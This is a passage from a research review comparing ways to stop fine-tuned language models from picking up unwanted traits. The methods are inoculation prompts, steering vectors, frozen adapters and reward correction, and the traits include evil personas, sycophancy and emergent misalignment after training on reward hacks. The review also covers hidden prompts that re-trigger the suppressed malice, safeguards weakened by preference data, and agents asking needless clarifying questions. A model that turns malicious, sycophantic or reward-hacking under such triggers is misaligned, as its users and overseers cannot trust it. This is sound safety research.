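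The methods differ much more when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues retrained the unprotected model with an evil score of 91.7 on the same data. Compared with retraining without protection, adding the vector lowered the score by 61.0 points and adding prompts lowered it by 0.7. The vector's effect ranged from a reduction of 8.9 points at a strength of 0.5 to 88.4 at a strength of 9. No bank of one to ten prompts lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

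At every strength, steering removed nearly as much of the existing trait as it prevented in a fresh model, with a difference of at most 2.8 points. The final score therefore depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on the model's starting score. The two-weight network with a fixed logit offset behaves the same way, but a prompt has little effect once the model already predicts malicious answers well.

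Prompts did somewhat better on a milder case. In a model with an evil score of 34.3, six prompts, each used alone, lowered the score by 8.7 points on average. Unprotected training lowered it by 3.9 points, so the prompts account for only 4.8. The vector brought the score down to 2.1. In models that had learned the trait over fewer training steps, single prompts removed about 9 to 10 points more than unprotected training did, and the vector removed about 31. The vector also cut existing pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9, while prompts cut it only to 80.2. Neither method did much against existing hallucination.

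### How much the choice of prompt matters

Most earlier work on inoculation prompting used one fixed prompt, which protects much better than a bank of prompts. On sycophantic data, the average score was 5.6 across nine prompts used singly, compared with 94.1 for unprotected training. The score rose to 41.1 with a bank of three prompts and 79.5 with a bank of five. With the sycophancy vector, it was 37.2 at a strength of 2 and 3.2 at a strength of 9, so the number of prompts alone can determine which site appears more effective.

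A prompt's position within the input also matters. Moving the three evil prompts from the user's message to the system message lowered the evil score from 31.6 to 13.2. The move may only strengthen the prompts' effect, since Wichers and colleagues found in preliminary runs that prompts in the system message also reduced useful abilities more.

Grant and colleagues checked whether any fixed prompt or vector would protect the model, whatever its content. Prompts with a random fact left the evil score at 97% of its unprotected level, and neutral instructions left it at 95%. Random and sycophancy vectors gave similar results, so an arbitrary cue offers almost no protection in this setting. Prompts asking for sycophancy were an exception, leaving 66% on average. Their individual scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0, so some prompts evidently protect against a trait they never mention.

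The results of both methods also depend on the system prompt used in testing. The researchers trained all the models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt for testing, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the prompted one. The unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the malice that remained after either method was therefore tied to the training prompt. Testing with a different prompt would make both methods look almost perfect, even though the malice returns under the original one.

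### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues applied the same matching rule to other traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to the evil trait on three other models. The matches were often loose because they tried a limited number of banks and strengths.

| Trait and model | Score, no protection | Score, vector | Score, prompts | Capitals, vector | Capitals, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | 36% | 30% |
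| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 65% | 40% |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 93% | 87% |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 | 98% | 75% |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 | 97% | 83% |

In every row, the model learned more capitals with the vector than with the prompts, so the vector was the weaker intervention, and this must account for some of the prompts' advantage. On Llama, however, it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Raising the vector's strength from 6 to 9 still left an evil score of 23.1 and made the model's answers less coherent, while a single prompt almost eliminated the trait and still let the model learn 83% of the capitals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompt blocked nearly all of the capitals, so a prompt's selectivity can depend on the model.

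Steering was at a disadvantage on Qwen3-4B. A persona vector is usually computed from the model's own malicious answers, but none of the 1,000 answers Qwen3-4B gave under evil instructions counted as evil, and nearly all were refusals. The researchers had to compute its vector from text written by Qwen2.5-14B instead. The prompt still worked very well, although it is one of those evil instructions. A prompt can evidently protect a model that refuses to obey it, perhaps because the instruction still makes ready-made malicious answers easier to predict. But a lower loss can't be the whole explanation, since the vector lowered the loss more than the prompt did and protected the model less.

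### Negating and combining traits

A trainer can add and subtract vectors in ways that are hard to express in a prompt. Other researchers tried this by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on maths answers in equal parts Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model use much more Spanish, as compensation would predict, but prompts forbidding Spanish made it use less. Perhaps naming the language makes the model more likely to use it, even when the prompt forbids it, much as the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the Hitler persona.

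Adding the Spanish and French vectors together nearly eliminated both languages and left German. Combining the prompts had a similar but much weaker effect. With the Spanish vector alone, the model produced more French than German, and subtracting a tenth of the German vector made the two almost equal.

In one test of a more realistic trait, sycophancy, Gemma 2B learned from examples in which it agrees with users who have correctly found a greatest common divisor. The risk is that it will also agree with users who are wrong. Steering with a vector made with prompts close to the task reduced this more than inoculation prompting did, and didn't harm the model's maths. But a vector made with general prompts about sycophancy did worse than inoculation prompting.

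In two other tests, on reward hacks and on deliberately wrong trivia answers, both methods reduced emergent misalignment to zero. Subtracting the evil vector increased misalignment after training on the reward hacks but not on the trivia answers.

Using the inoculation prompt at test time usually caused less misbehaviour in steered models than in prompted ones, though the two were about equal for reward hacks. This comparison is biased towards steering, because the steered models never saw that prompt in training. The equivalent test for a steered model is to put its vector back. This was also tried, but the vector did little to cause misalignment even in unprotected models, so a low rate of misalignment doesn't show that the steered models had no conditional behaviour.

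The low rates of misalignment make the comparison harder still. Without protection, only 1.4% of answers were misaligned after training on reward hacks and 2.6% after training on wrong trivia answers. These rates are averages over eight questions, so 1.4% could mean that one question gets misaligned answers 11% of the time and the other seven never do. Sampling more answers per question would measure that question's rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for other questions. If two methods both reduce such low rates to zero, we can't tell which works better. The language experiments have much larger effects, so they are better evidence that steering can do things prompts can't.

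### Putting the trait in a frozen adapter

Riché and colleagues compared their inoculation adapter with prompts and steering in nine setups, using models from five families. In one, the training data are dangerous extreme-sports advice translated into French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers a model had rewritten to be badly misaligned, then froze it while training a task adapter on the French advice.

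They tested two further versions in which a small trainable gate controls the frozen adapter. For an input x, the gated adapter adds

B(g ⊙ Ax), where g = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of g is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales one of the adapter's r channels. The gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times faster than the task adapter, so training can weaken the trait where it doesn't help fit the data. The "complementary" version also multiplies the task adapter's channels by 1 − g, so each adapter is strong where the other is weak.

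To average over setups, Riché and colleagues put both traits on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the original model's score. For the desired trait, 1 is the score after training on clean data, and for the undesired trait, it is the score after unprotected training.

The plain adapter suppressed the undesired trait strongly but kept less of the desired one than prompting or steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the desired trait as steering did and suppressed the undesired one more. The complementary version kept about as much of the desired trait as unprotected training did and suppressed the undesired one about as much as steering did. This may be because its task adapter runs at reduced strength during training and at full strength once the gates are removed, which would amplify everything it has learned.

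The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large any advantage is, and results varied greatly between setups. In the tests of emergent misalignment, the uncertainty may be even greater than the intervals suggest, because they were calculated as if the 480 answers to 48 questions were independent.

The baselines had one advantage in four setups, where the researchers picked the best of three prompts and the best of three vectors but trained only one plain adapter per setup. However, they steered at a strength of 5 throughout, and Grant and colleagues' runs show that the right strength varies a lot between traits and models. The researchers didn't match strength across the methods, so it could account for part of the difference between them.

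The protection depends on what the adapter contains. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the desired and the undesired trait, as a fixed but irrelevant cue would. But the adapter's training data didn't have to resemble the task. Adapters trained on the same questions as the task protected no better on average than those trained on unrelated conversations.

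### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

Three of the nine setups involve traits that the model won't or can't show on request. In the first, Llama-3.1-70B trains on French answers written in a cipher. The letter at position i in a word, counting from zero, moves forward by 7 + i places in the alphabet (starting again from zero after 20), so "le" becomes "sm". The model should learn to speak French without learning to use the cipher. It can't follow the cipher's rule even when a prompt states it.

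After training on 50,000 answers in enciphered French, an unprotected model began to write in the cipher, although the decoded French was still poor. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent this. With all three kinds of adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

The second trait is hate speech, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses to produce. The third is sycophancy in Gemma-2-27b, a base model that follows instructions unreliably. Steering worked on the cipher and hate speech, but only the adapters reduced sycophancy, and they did so only partly.

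The vectors for these traits were also harder to make. Riché and colleagues could not find enough pairs of answers that clearly differed in the trait, so they used the 100 pairs with the largest differences for each pair of contrasting prompts. Steering therefore needs some contrast between answers, even if neither clearly demonstrates the trait. The adapter needs only examples of the trait to train on, and another model can write them. That makes it the most widely applicable of the three, though it requires an additional training run.

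A refusal alone doesn't show that a prompt will fail. Qwen3-4B also refused evil instructions, but one of those instructions still protected it almost completely.

### Unexpected triggers

Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that bring back the undesired trait without asking for it. In three setups, they tested system prompts that negate the inoculation prompt, copy its sentence structure, share its keywords or refer to the subject of the training data. One was "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice." After inoculation prompting, all four kinds brought the trait back.

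The plain adapter added no such triggers in these tests. The gated version had a few weak ones, and the complementary version had some clear ones, though these were much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. A user can accidentally type something close to an inoculation prompt but can't reattach a discarded adapter. Still, the gated versions show that removing the adapter doesn't guarantee that the model will have no triggers.

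Hand-written prompts could miss some triggers, so Riché and colleagues also ran an automated search in two of the setups. An AI auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model without directly requesting the trait. The researchers pooled the 50 user messages that produced the worst answers from each model and tested every model on the whole pool. Models trained with the plain or gated adapter were no more misaligned on these messages than the original model. The researchers consider this weak evidence because another search could find triggers that this one missed.

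### Comparisons in preference training

The comparisons so far are all between prompts, vectors and adapters in supervised fine-tuning. Bhalla and colleagues also tested corrections to the loss, but they trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In a controlled test, they first altered the training data for 5% of the prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins. Prompting, steering and correcting the reward all reduced these traits considerably. Token filtering, which removes individual tokens from the training signal, did too, but it worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which are hard to trace to particular tokens.

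They then turned to Dolci, a public dataset used to train open models. Preference training on Dolci makes a model use more bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent one of these at a time and counted the results by searching the text. They measured success as

recovery = (rate after ordinary training − rate with the intervention) / (rate after ordinary training − rate before training)

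If preference training raises the share of answers with tables from 10% to 30%, an intervention that ends at 15% has a recovery of 75%.

Token filtering and reward correction did best overall, usually with little loss of accuracy on general tests. However, the results depended heavily on how the researchers detected the style, so two corrections at the same site can behave quite differently. A linear probe trained to find bold text seemed to respond to formatting in general, so using it also reduced tables and emojis. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many narrow features, had fewer side effects but removed less of the target style.

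Training on Dolci also weakens safeguards, because some of its chosen answers comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward correction fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Unlike filtering, which can at most remove the examples that teach compliance, a larger correction to the reward can make the model refuse more than it did before. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers left it out of the published results.

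Steering on the chosen answers worked poorly and weakened the refusal vector's effect on the finished models. Computing a new vector from the trained model restored only part of that effect. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of these answers were refusals that the data taught the model to avoid. The vector already accounted for them, so there was less pressure during training to make refusals rarer.

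No method did well on behaviours that occur only with certain kinds of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of these, including invented links in answers about sensitive subjects and flattery in answers about physics. Only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement, even with the best method for each behaviour.

Increasing a trait that the data clearly contain was easier. Reversing the sign of the reward correction made a model steadily more playful, though its general accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the size of the correction. None of these tests matched the methods by dose, but the accuracy reported with each result shows at least part of the harm to the model.

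### Results by site

Token filtering is not in the table because it adds nothing to the model. "Not tested" marks combinations that the comparisons above did not include. The first three rows use the matched doses and show evil scores or changes in those scores.

| Outcome | Prompt at the input | Vector in hidden activations | Frozen adapter across layers | Correction to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
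| New evil trait, Qwen2.5-7B (91.7 unprotected) | 31.6 | 33.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| New evil trait, Llama-3.1-8B (90.9 unprotected) | 0.9 | 55.8, with a loose match | Not tested | Not tested |
| Existing evil trait, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.7 | −61.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Traits a prompt can't elicit | Among the weakest methods | Worked in two of three setups | Worked in all three, partly in one | Not tested |
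| Unexpected triggers | Many, often strong | Usually weaker than with prompts | None new with the plain version | Not tested |
| Strengthening a trait by reversing the method | Failed | Worked in most settings | Not tested | Worked for playfulness |
| Excess formatting from preference data | Less effective than reward correction | Less effective than reward correction | Not tested | Among the best methods |
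| Safeguards weakened by preference data | No consistent gain | Better on rejected than on chosen answers | Not tested | Most consistent gain |

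## What mediation analysis shows about where an effect travels

Comparing finished models shows that prompts, vectors and adapters can have different results, but not how their effects travel through the network. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an internal component, such as an attention head or a layer's feed-forward part (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Experiments have found that the component carrying most of a vector's effect is often not the right place to intervene during training.

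### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a steering vector raises h, the amount of malice in the residual stream, from 1 to 2. A later MLP reads h and outputs m = 2h, and the logit for a malicious answer is z = h + m. The vector raises z from 3 to 6, so its total effect is 3. The indirect effect through the MLP is the part caused by the change in m. The direct effect is the part that would remain if m stayed the same.

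Activation patching separates the two. A researcher runs the model with and without the vector, then repeats one run with a single component's activation copied from the other.

| Run | h | m | z = h + m | z = h × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| With the vector | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Without the vector, but m from the steered run | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| With the vector, but m from the unsteered run | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

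When z = h + m, copying the steered m into the unsteered run raises z by 2, which is the indirect effect. Steering while holding m at its unsteered value raises z by 1, which is the direct effect. The two add up to the total effect of 3, two thirds of which passes through the MLP.

In the last column, a later layer multiplies h by m. The total effect is 6, but the direct and indirect effects are 2 each, because the remaining 2 appears only when h and m change together. Inserting the steered m produces a third of the total effect, while freezing m removes two thirds of it. The percentage of an effect attributed to a component therefore depends on whether the researcher inserted its steered value or froze it.

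Components' shares of an effect can also add up to more than the total. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which one component affects the output only through a second. Patching either component alone restores the whole effect, so adding their separate scores counts it twice.

Some mediation analyses use regression instead of patching. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector while it answered multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence, 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence, and 39% to a direct effect. These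 add up to about 132%, which can happen because the regression is nonlinear. We also learn little from the analysis about the effect's route inside the network, because they measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, including abstention. The model chooses the most probable option, so the supposed mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome.

### Vectors near the output

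Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used patching to give a more detailed picture in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Each vector started at zero. The table shows mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks for some of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0.

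| What training changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Vector at layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| All weights | 43.8% |

A single vector in the middle of the network achieved 87% of the gain from training all the weights, and one at the last layer achieved about half. The gain is partly less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already scores 24.8% if it always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, which the researchers trace to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector can therefore do badly at a given layer for reasons unrelated to what the model represents there.

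The last-layer vector has no later layers to pass through, so it acts much like a constant logit offset that favours certain tokens. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix showed that it favoured the token "To" most, and it had its largest effect on the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step". With greedy decoding, adding that word worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps favouring the same tokens throughout the answer.

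The next-to-last vector passes through one more layer. Sinii and colleagues inserted the vector at three points in that layer of the Qwen model:

- Before attention, as in training, it gave its full gain.
- Between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of the gain.
- After the MLP, it did about as well as the last-layer vector.

The difference between the last two conditions measures the MLP's contribution. To measure attention's contribution, they added the vector to the inputs of individual attention heads' queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what information it copies from them. Adding the vector only to one head's values recovered the full gain, while adding it to any single set of queries or keys had little effect.

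The value path can work in this way without changing where the model attends. If a head gives token j the weight a_j, and the weights add up to 1, then adding the same vector s to every token gives

Σ_j a_j (x_j + s)W_V = Σ_j a_j x_j W_V + sW_V

where W_V is the head's value matrix and normalisation is left aside. The extra term is the same whatever the attention weights are. The head therefore just converts s into another constant vector before the MLP receives it. A new vector trained directly between attention and the MLP reached 38.8%, so the earlier position had no advantage.

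The result was less clear for Llama, where inserting the vector after attention kept about 70% of its gain, but no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained at that point again did as well as the original.

A few layers after an early vector was added, the change it caused was nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that later layer. Different directions can have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals, but neither worked as well. Although they took different routes, the vectors from all layers except the last caused similar average changes by the end of the network, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's change had a cosine of only about 0.21 with theirs.

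A vector added near the logits can do little more than favour the same tokens in every context, while one added in the middle layers can have effects that depend on the context, because later layers process it. A last-layer vector added during fine-tuning should therefore have the same limits as a constant offset. However, these experiments kept the weights fixed and left the vectors in the finished model, so they show what a vector can do at each layer but not what the weights would learn if they were trained with the vector in place.

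### A vector in the middle

The last two layers are easy to analyse, but preventative steering usually adds its vector much earlier. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors for refusal in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the next token.

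To check the estimates, they steered each model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. Letting steering change only about 8 to 11% of the connections from the steering layer onwards preserved 85% of the effect on the logits. In the two models where they also tested a random set of connections twice that size, it preserved less than 10% of the effect.

Nearly all of the most important connections led to attention values, MLPs and the output matrix, as in the work on maths vectors, rather than to attention queries or keys. Freezing every attention pattern at its unsteered state reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. This is compatible with Meral and colleagues' finding that attention carried much of a vector's benefit in an image generator, because a head with a frozen pattern can still copy information that the vector has changed.

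Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of making the vector: a difference of means, training on examples of the desired behaviour, and training on contrasting pairs. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but shared at least about 90% of their important connections. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others. At a given layer, the route may therefore depend more on the behaviour and the site than on the exact vector. The three methods always used the same layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the route would change at another one.

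### Machinery that existed before training

Training may also strengthen a route that the model already has. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes and tested whether it followed information in its prompt that contradicted what it had already learned. Five reinforcement-learning recipes had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting information helped moderately, and DPO, a preference-training method, helped most. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the rate of following the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4%.

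Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta computed a direction at layer 21 by subtracting the mean activation when the model followed its memory from the mean activation when it followed the prompt. They also switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most. When they repeated the search in the trained models they examined, seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same. None of these heads was among the top eight for recalling facts from memory.

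They then tested whether the original direction could reproduce the effect of training. On 137 questions, the starting model followed the prompt 64 times and the DPO model 104 times. Adding the direction to the starting model raised its count to 80, recovering 40% of the gain from training. At the strength used, however, steering shifted the model's predictions more than their limit allowed. The strongest setting that passed all their checks for side effects recovered 35%, while a prompt asking the model to rely on the context recovered 30%.

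Subtracting the direction from the trained models had a larger effect. The DPO model then followed the prompt in 42.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% when the researchers subtracted a random direction. For the model with supervised training on conflicts, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Subtracting the direction removed more than training had added, since both models fell below the starting model's 46.7%. In the DPO model, it also increased the share of answers that did not clearly follow either source. These results show that the trained behaviour depends on this direction, but not that the whole gain passed through it.

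The adding experiment is better evidence about the gain, but it leaves 60% of it unexplained. The trained model may also use other directions, or it may apply this one more selectively than adding a constant vector does. The direction is "pre-existing" only in a limited sense, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. Still, the result makes it plausible that a vector can replace part of what training would otherwise teach, which preventative steering requires.

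The best layer for the intervention differed between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting the direction at layer 15 lowered the rate by 19.6 points, while subtracting it at layer 21 lowered the rate by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

### From locating a fact to editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to test the idea, from earlier research on factual knowledge, that one should change a model where it stores something. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activations in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the original probability returns. Layers that restore a lot of it appear to carry the fact.

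Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited the same facts with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. The results suggest that tracing did not find the right place to edit, because edits generally worked no better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

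The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

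They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can then override the stored fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. On this view, tracing can correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work.

Later work shows that the mismatch depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In LLaDA, the best layers for editing closely matched the tracing results (correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other methods of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so an error in the tracing method probably doesn't explain the difference.

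### Choosing where to steer

Localisation has been more useful for steering than for editing weights. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for attention heads that control a quality of a long answer, such as whether it is in verse. They ran a model on a request for prose, but replaced one head's activation with its value from the same request for verse. Each head's score was

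log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

with that replacement in place. They then steered the heads with the highest scores.

Across three models and three tasks, steering the heads chosen by mediation analysis succeeded 40% of the time, averaged over many strengths and numbers of heads. Heads chosen with linear probes gave 34%, and random heads gave 27%. The advantage depended on how the researchers made the steering vector. With a difference of means, at least one version of their method was significantly better than the alternative in 94% of comparisons. With a vector learned by training on the desired answers, that share fell to 44%. Training may make up for a poor choice of site by finding a direction that works there. In some cases, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones.

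Sankaranarayanan and colleagues present their result as stronger evidence for localisation than Hase and colleagues' result. The two results are easy to reconcile, because patching a head and steering it both change the same activation and leave the weights alone. An edit or a training run changes the weights, which is further from what patching measures.

Even for steering, finding a concept at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering there will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe could read five kinds of factual concept from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the best predictor of what stronger steering would do was the model's response to weak steering in a trial. Measurements of where the model represents something added little to the prediction.

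### Choosing where to train

*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's activation can be important in patching even if the component only passes on what earlier components computed. In that case, training the component's own weights might not reproduce the behaviour.

Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on three question-answering tasks, then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, one component at a time, testing 384 attention heads and 24 MLPs. Inserting the five best components together recovered 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning in predicting the answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, 103% on biomedical questions, and 34% on maths problems.

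These figures may be high partly because much of the improvement came from predicting the token that ends the answer, which accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and about 60% on biomedical questions. Changing a few components may be enough to teach a model to stop after a one-word answer, while a worked maths solution requires changes in more places.

Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters on selected layers, with the same number of trainable weights in every comparison. The table gives the loss on test questions, averaged over nine adapter sizes (lower is better).

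| Layers with adapters | Maths | MMLU | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Chosen at random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All layers, at lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On maths, the layers selected by patching did worse than randomly selected ones. On the other tasks they did slightly better, but the differences were within the variation between training runs. The test was not ideal, because Asiaee ranked the layers by their attention heads even though MLPs were usually the most important components.

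A bound in the same paper separates two requirements for success:

adapter's loss ≤ fully fine-tuned model's loss + K(δ + ε)

Here δ is the distance between the outputs of the patched and fully fine-tuned models, ε is the distance between the outputs of the adapter and the patched model, and K is a constant. Good localisation makes δ small, but ε can still be large because the adapter has to produce the inserted activations with its own limited weights.

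Another test had more varied results. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small agents that asked needless questions about clear requests, such as which draft to send when only one matched. In five models, they found a direction and layer where changing a single coordinate turned 72–100% of these questions into actions. They then used the same corrections to train two adapters, one only on the layers around that site and the other on all layers.

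The local adapter was reliably better only in Qwen2.5-3B. It removed most of the needless questions while keeping the useful ones, whereas the adapter on all layers lost too many useful questions. In Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models, the adapter on all layers did better. In Phi-4, the local adapter's success varied between runs. The adapters on all layers also had more trainable weights (in Qwen, 15 million compared with 3.3 million), so location wasn't the only difference. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance for predicting where local training would work, one based on the geometry of the direction and the other on the depth of the layer, but both failed on new models.

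Asiaee's procedure could also help compare objects added at different sites. A researcher could train one model with a prompt and another with a vector, remove the prompt and the vector, and copy activations from each trained model into the original model, one component at a time. If different components accounted for the change in the two models, the site would have affected where the network learned, even if both models gave similar answers.

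## How the layers that learn affect what generalizes

Even if a prompt and a vector made different layers learn, this would matter for safety only if learning in different layers leads to different behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it does directly, by choosing which layers could change.

### One line for many training runs

They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. Some runs used unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others used sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. A judge classified each fine-tuned model's answers on the training subject and on others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. The in-domain rate is the share of unsafe (or sycophantic) answers on the training subject,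 and the out-of-domain rate is the share on another subject.

For each pair of subjects, the two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transform:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β measures how quickly the trait appears on the other subject as the model learns it on the training subject, and α sets the rate on the other subject when the rate on the training subject is 50%.

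For example, if β is 0.63 and α is −0.5 (an invented value), an in-domain rate of 84% becomes 1. The formula then gives 0.63 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.13, which converts back to an out-of-domain rate of 55%. The table compares this line with a flatter one that has the same α.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
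| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

When α is the same, a flatter line helps only if the model has learned the trait well. It makes things slightly worse when the in-domain rate is below 50%.

When all layers could learn, runs from all five models fell near the same line. The line explained 97% of the variation in generalization from medical to do-it-yourself advice, and at least about 90% for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results. Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. OLMo was sometimes an outlier. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39–0.66 for the other models.

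The usual training settings mostly moved a model along its line. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, and in Qwen2.5-14B they also varied the number of passes through the data, the amount of data, the weight decay and the LoRA rank. Changing the weight decay, raising the rank from 1 to 256, or training the full matrices instead altered the slope by at most 0.13. Using these settings to reduce unsafe answers on other subjects therefore mostly works by teaching the model less of the trait.

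*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) does not necessarily contradict this. It reports that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in 71% of cases while keeping 93% of task performance on average. A single line can produce a similar tradeoff. With α = −2.5 and β = 1, reducing the in-domain rate from 98% to 84% reduces the out-of-domain rate from 31% to 7%. Task performance is also a different measure from the in-domain rate of a trait.

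Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the rate of insecure code rose, unevenly, from 1.4% to 5.4%. The trait spread less as the model learned more of the narrow task, so these runs do not fit a single rising relationship between the two. They used one seed and one learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt saw no such decline in the 14B and 7B models, where misalignment was low at every rank. LoRA rank may therefore matter for larger models or for data whose harm is less obvious than bad medical advice.

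### Training three layers at a time

Mukherjee and colleagues then froze all but three consecutive layers. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, each covering one model and one pair of subjects. The slope generally fell gradually as the trained layers moved deeper.

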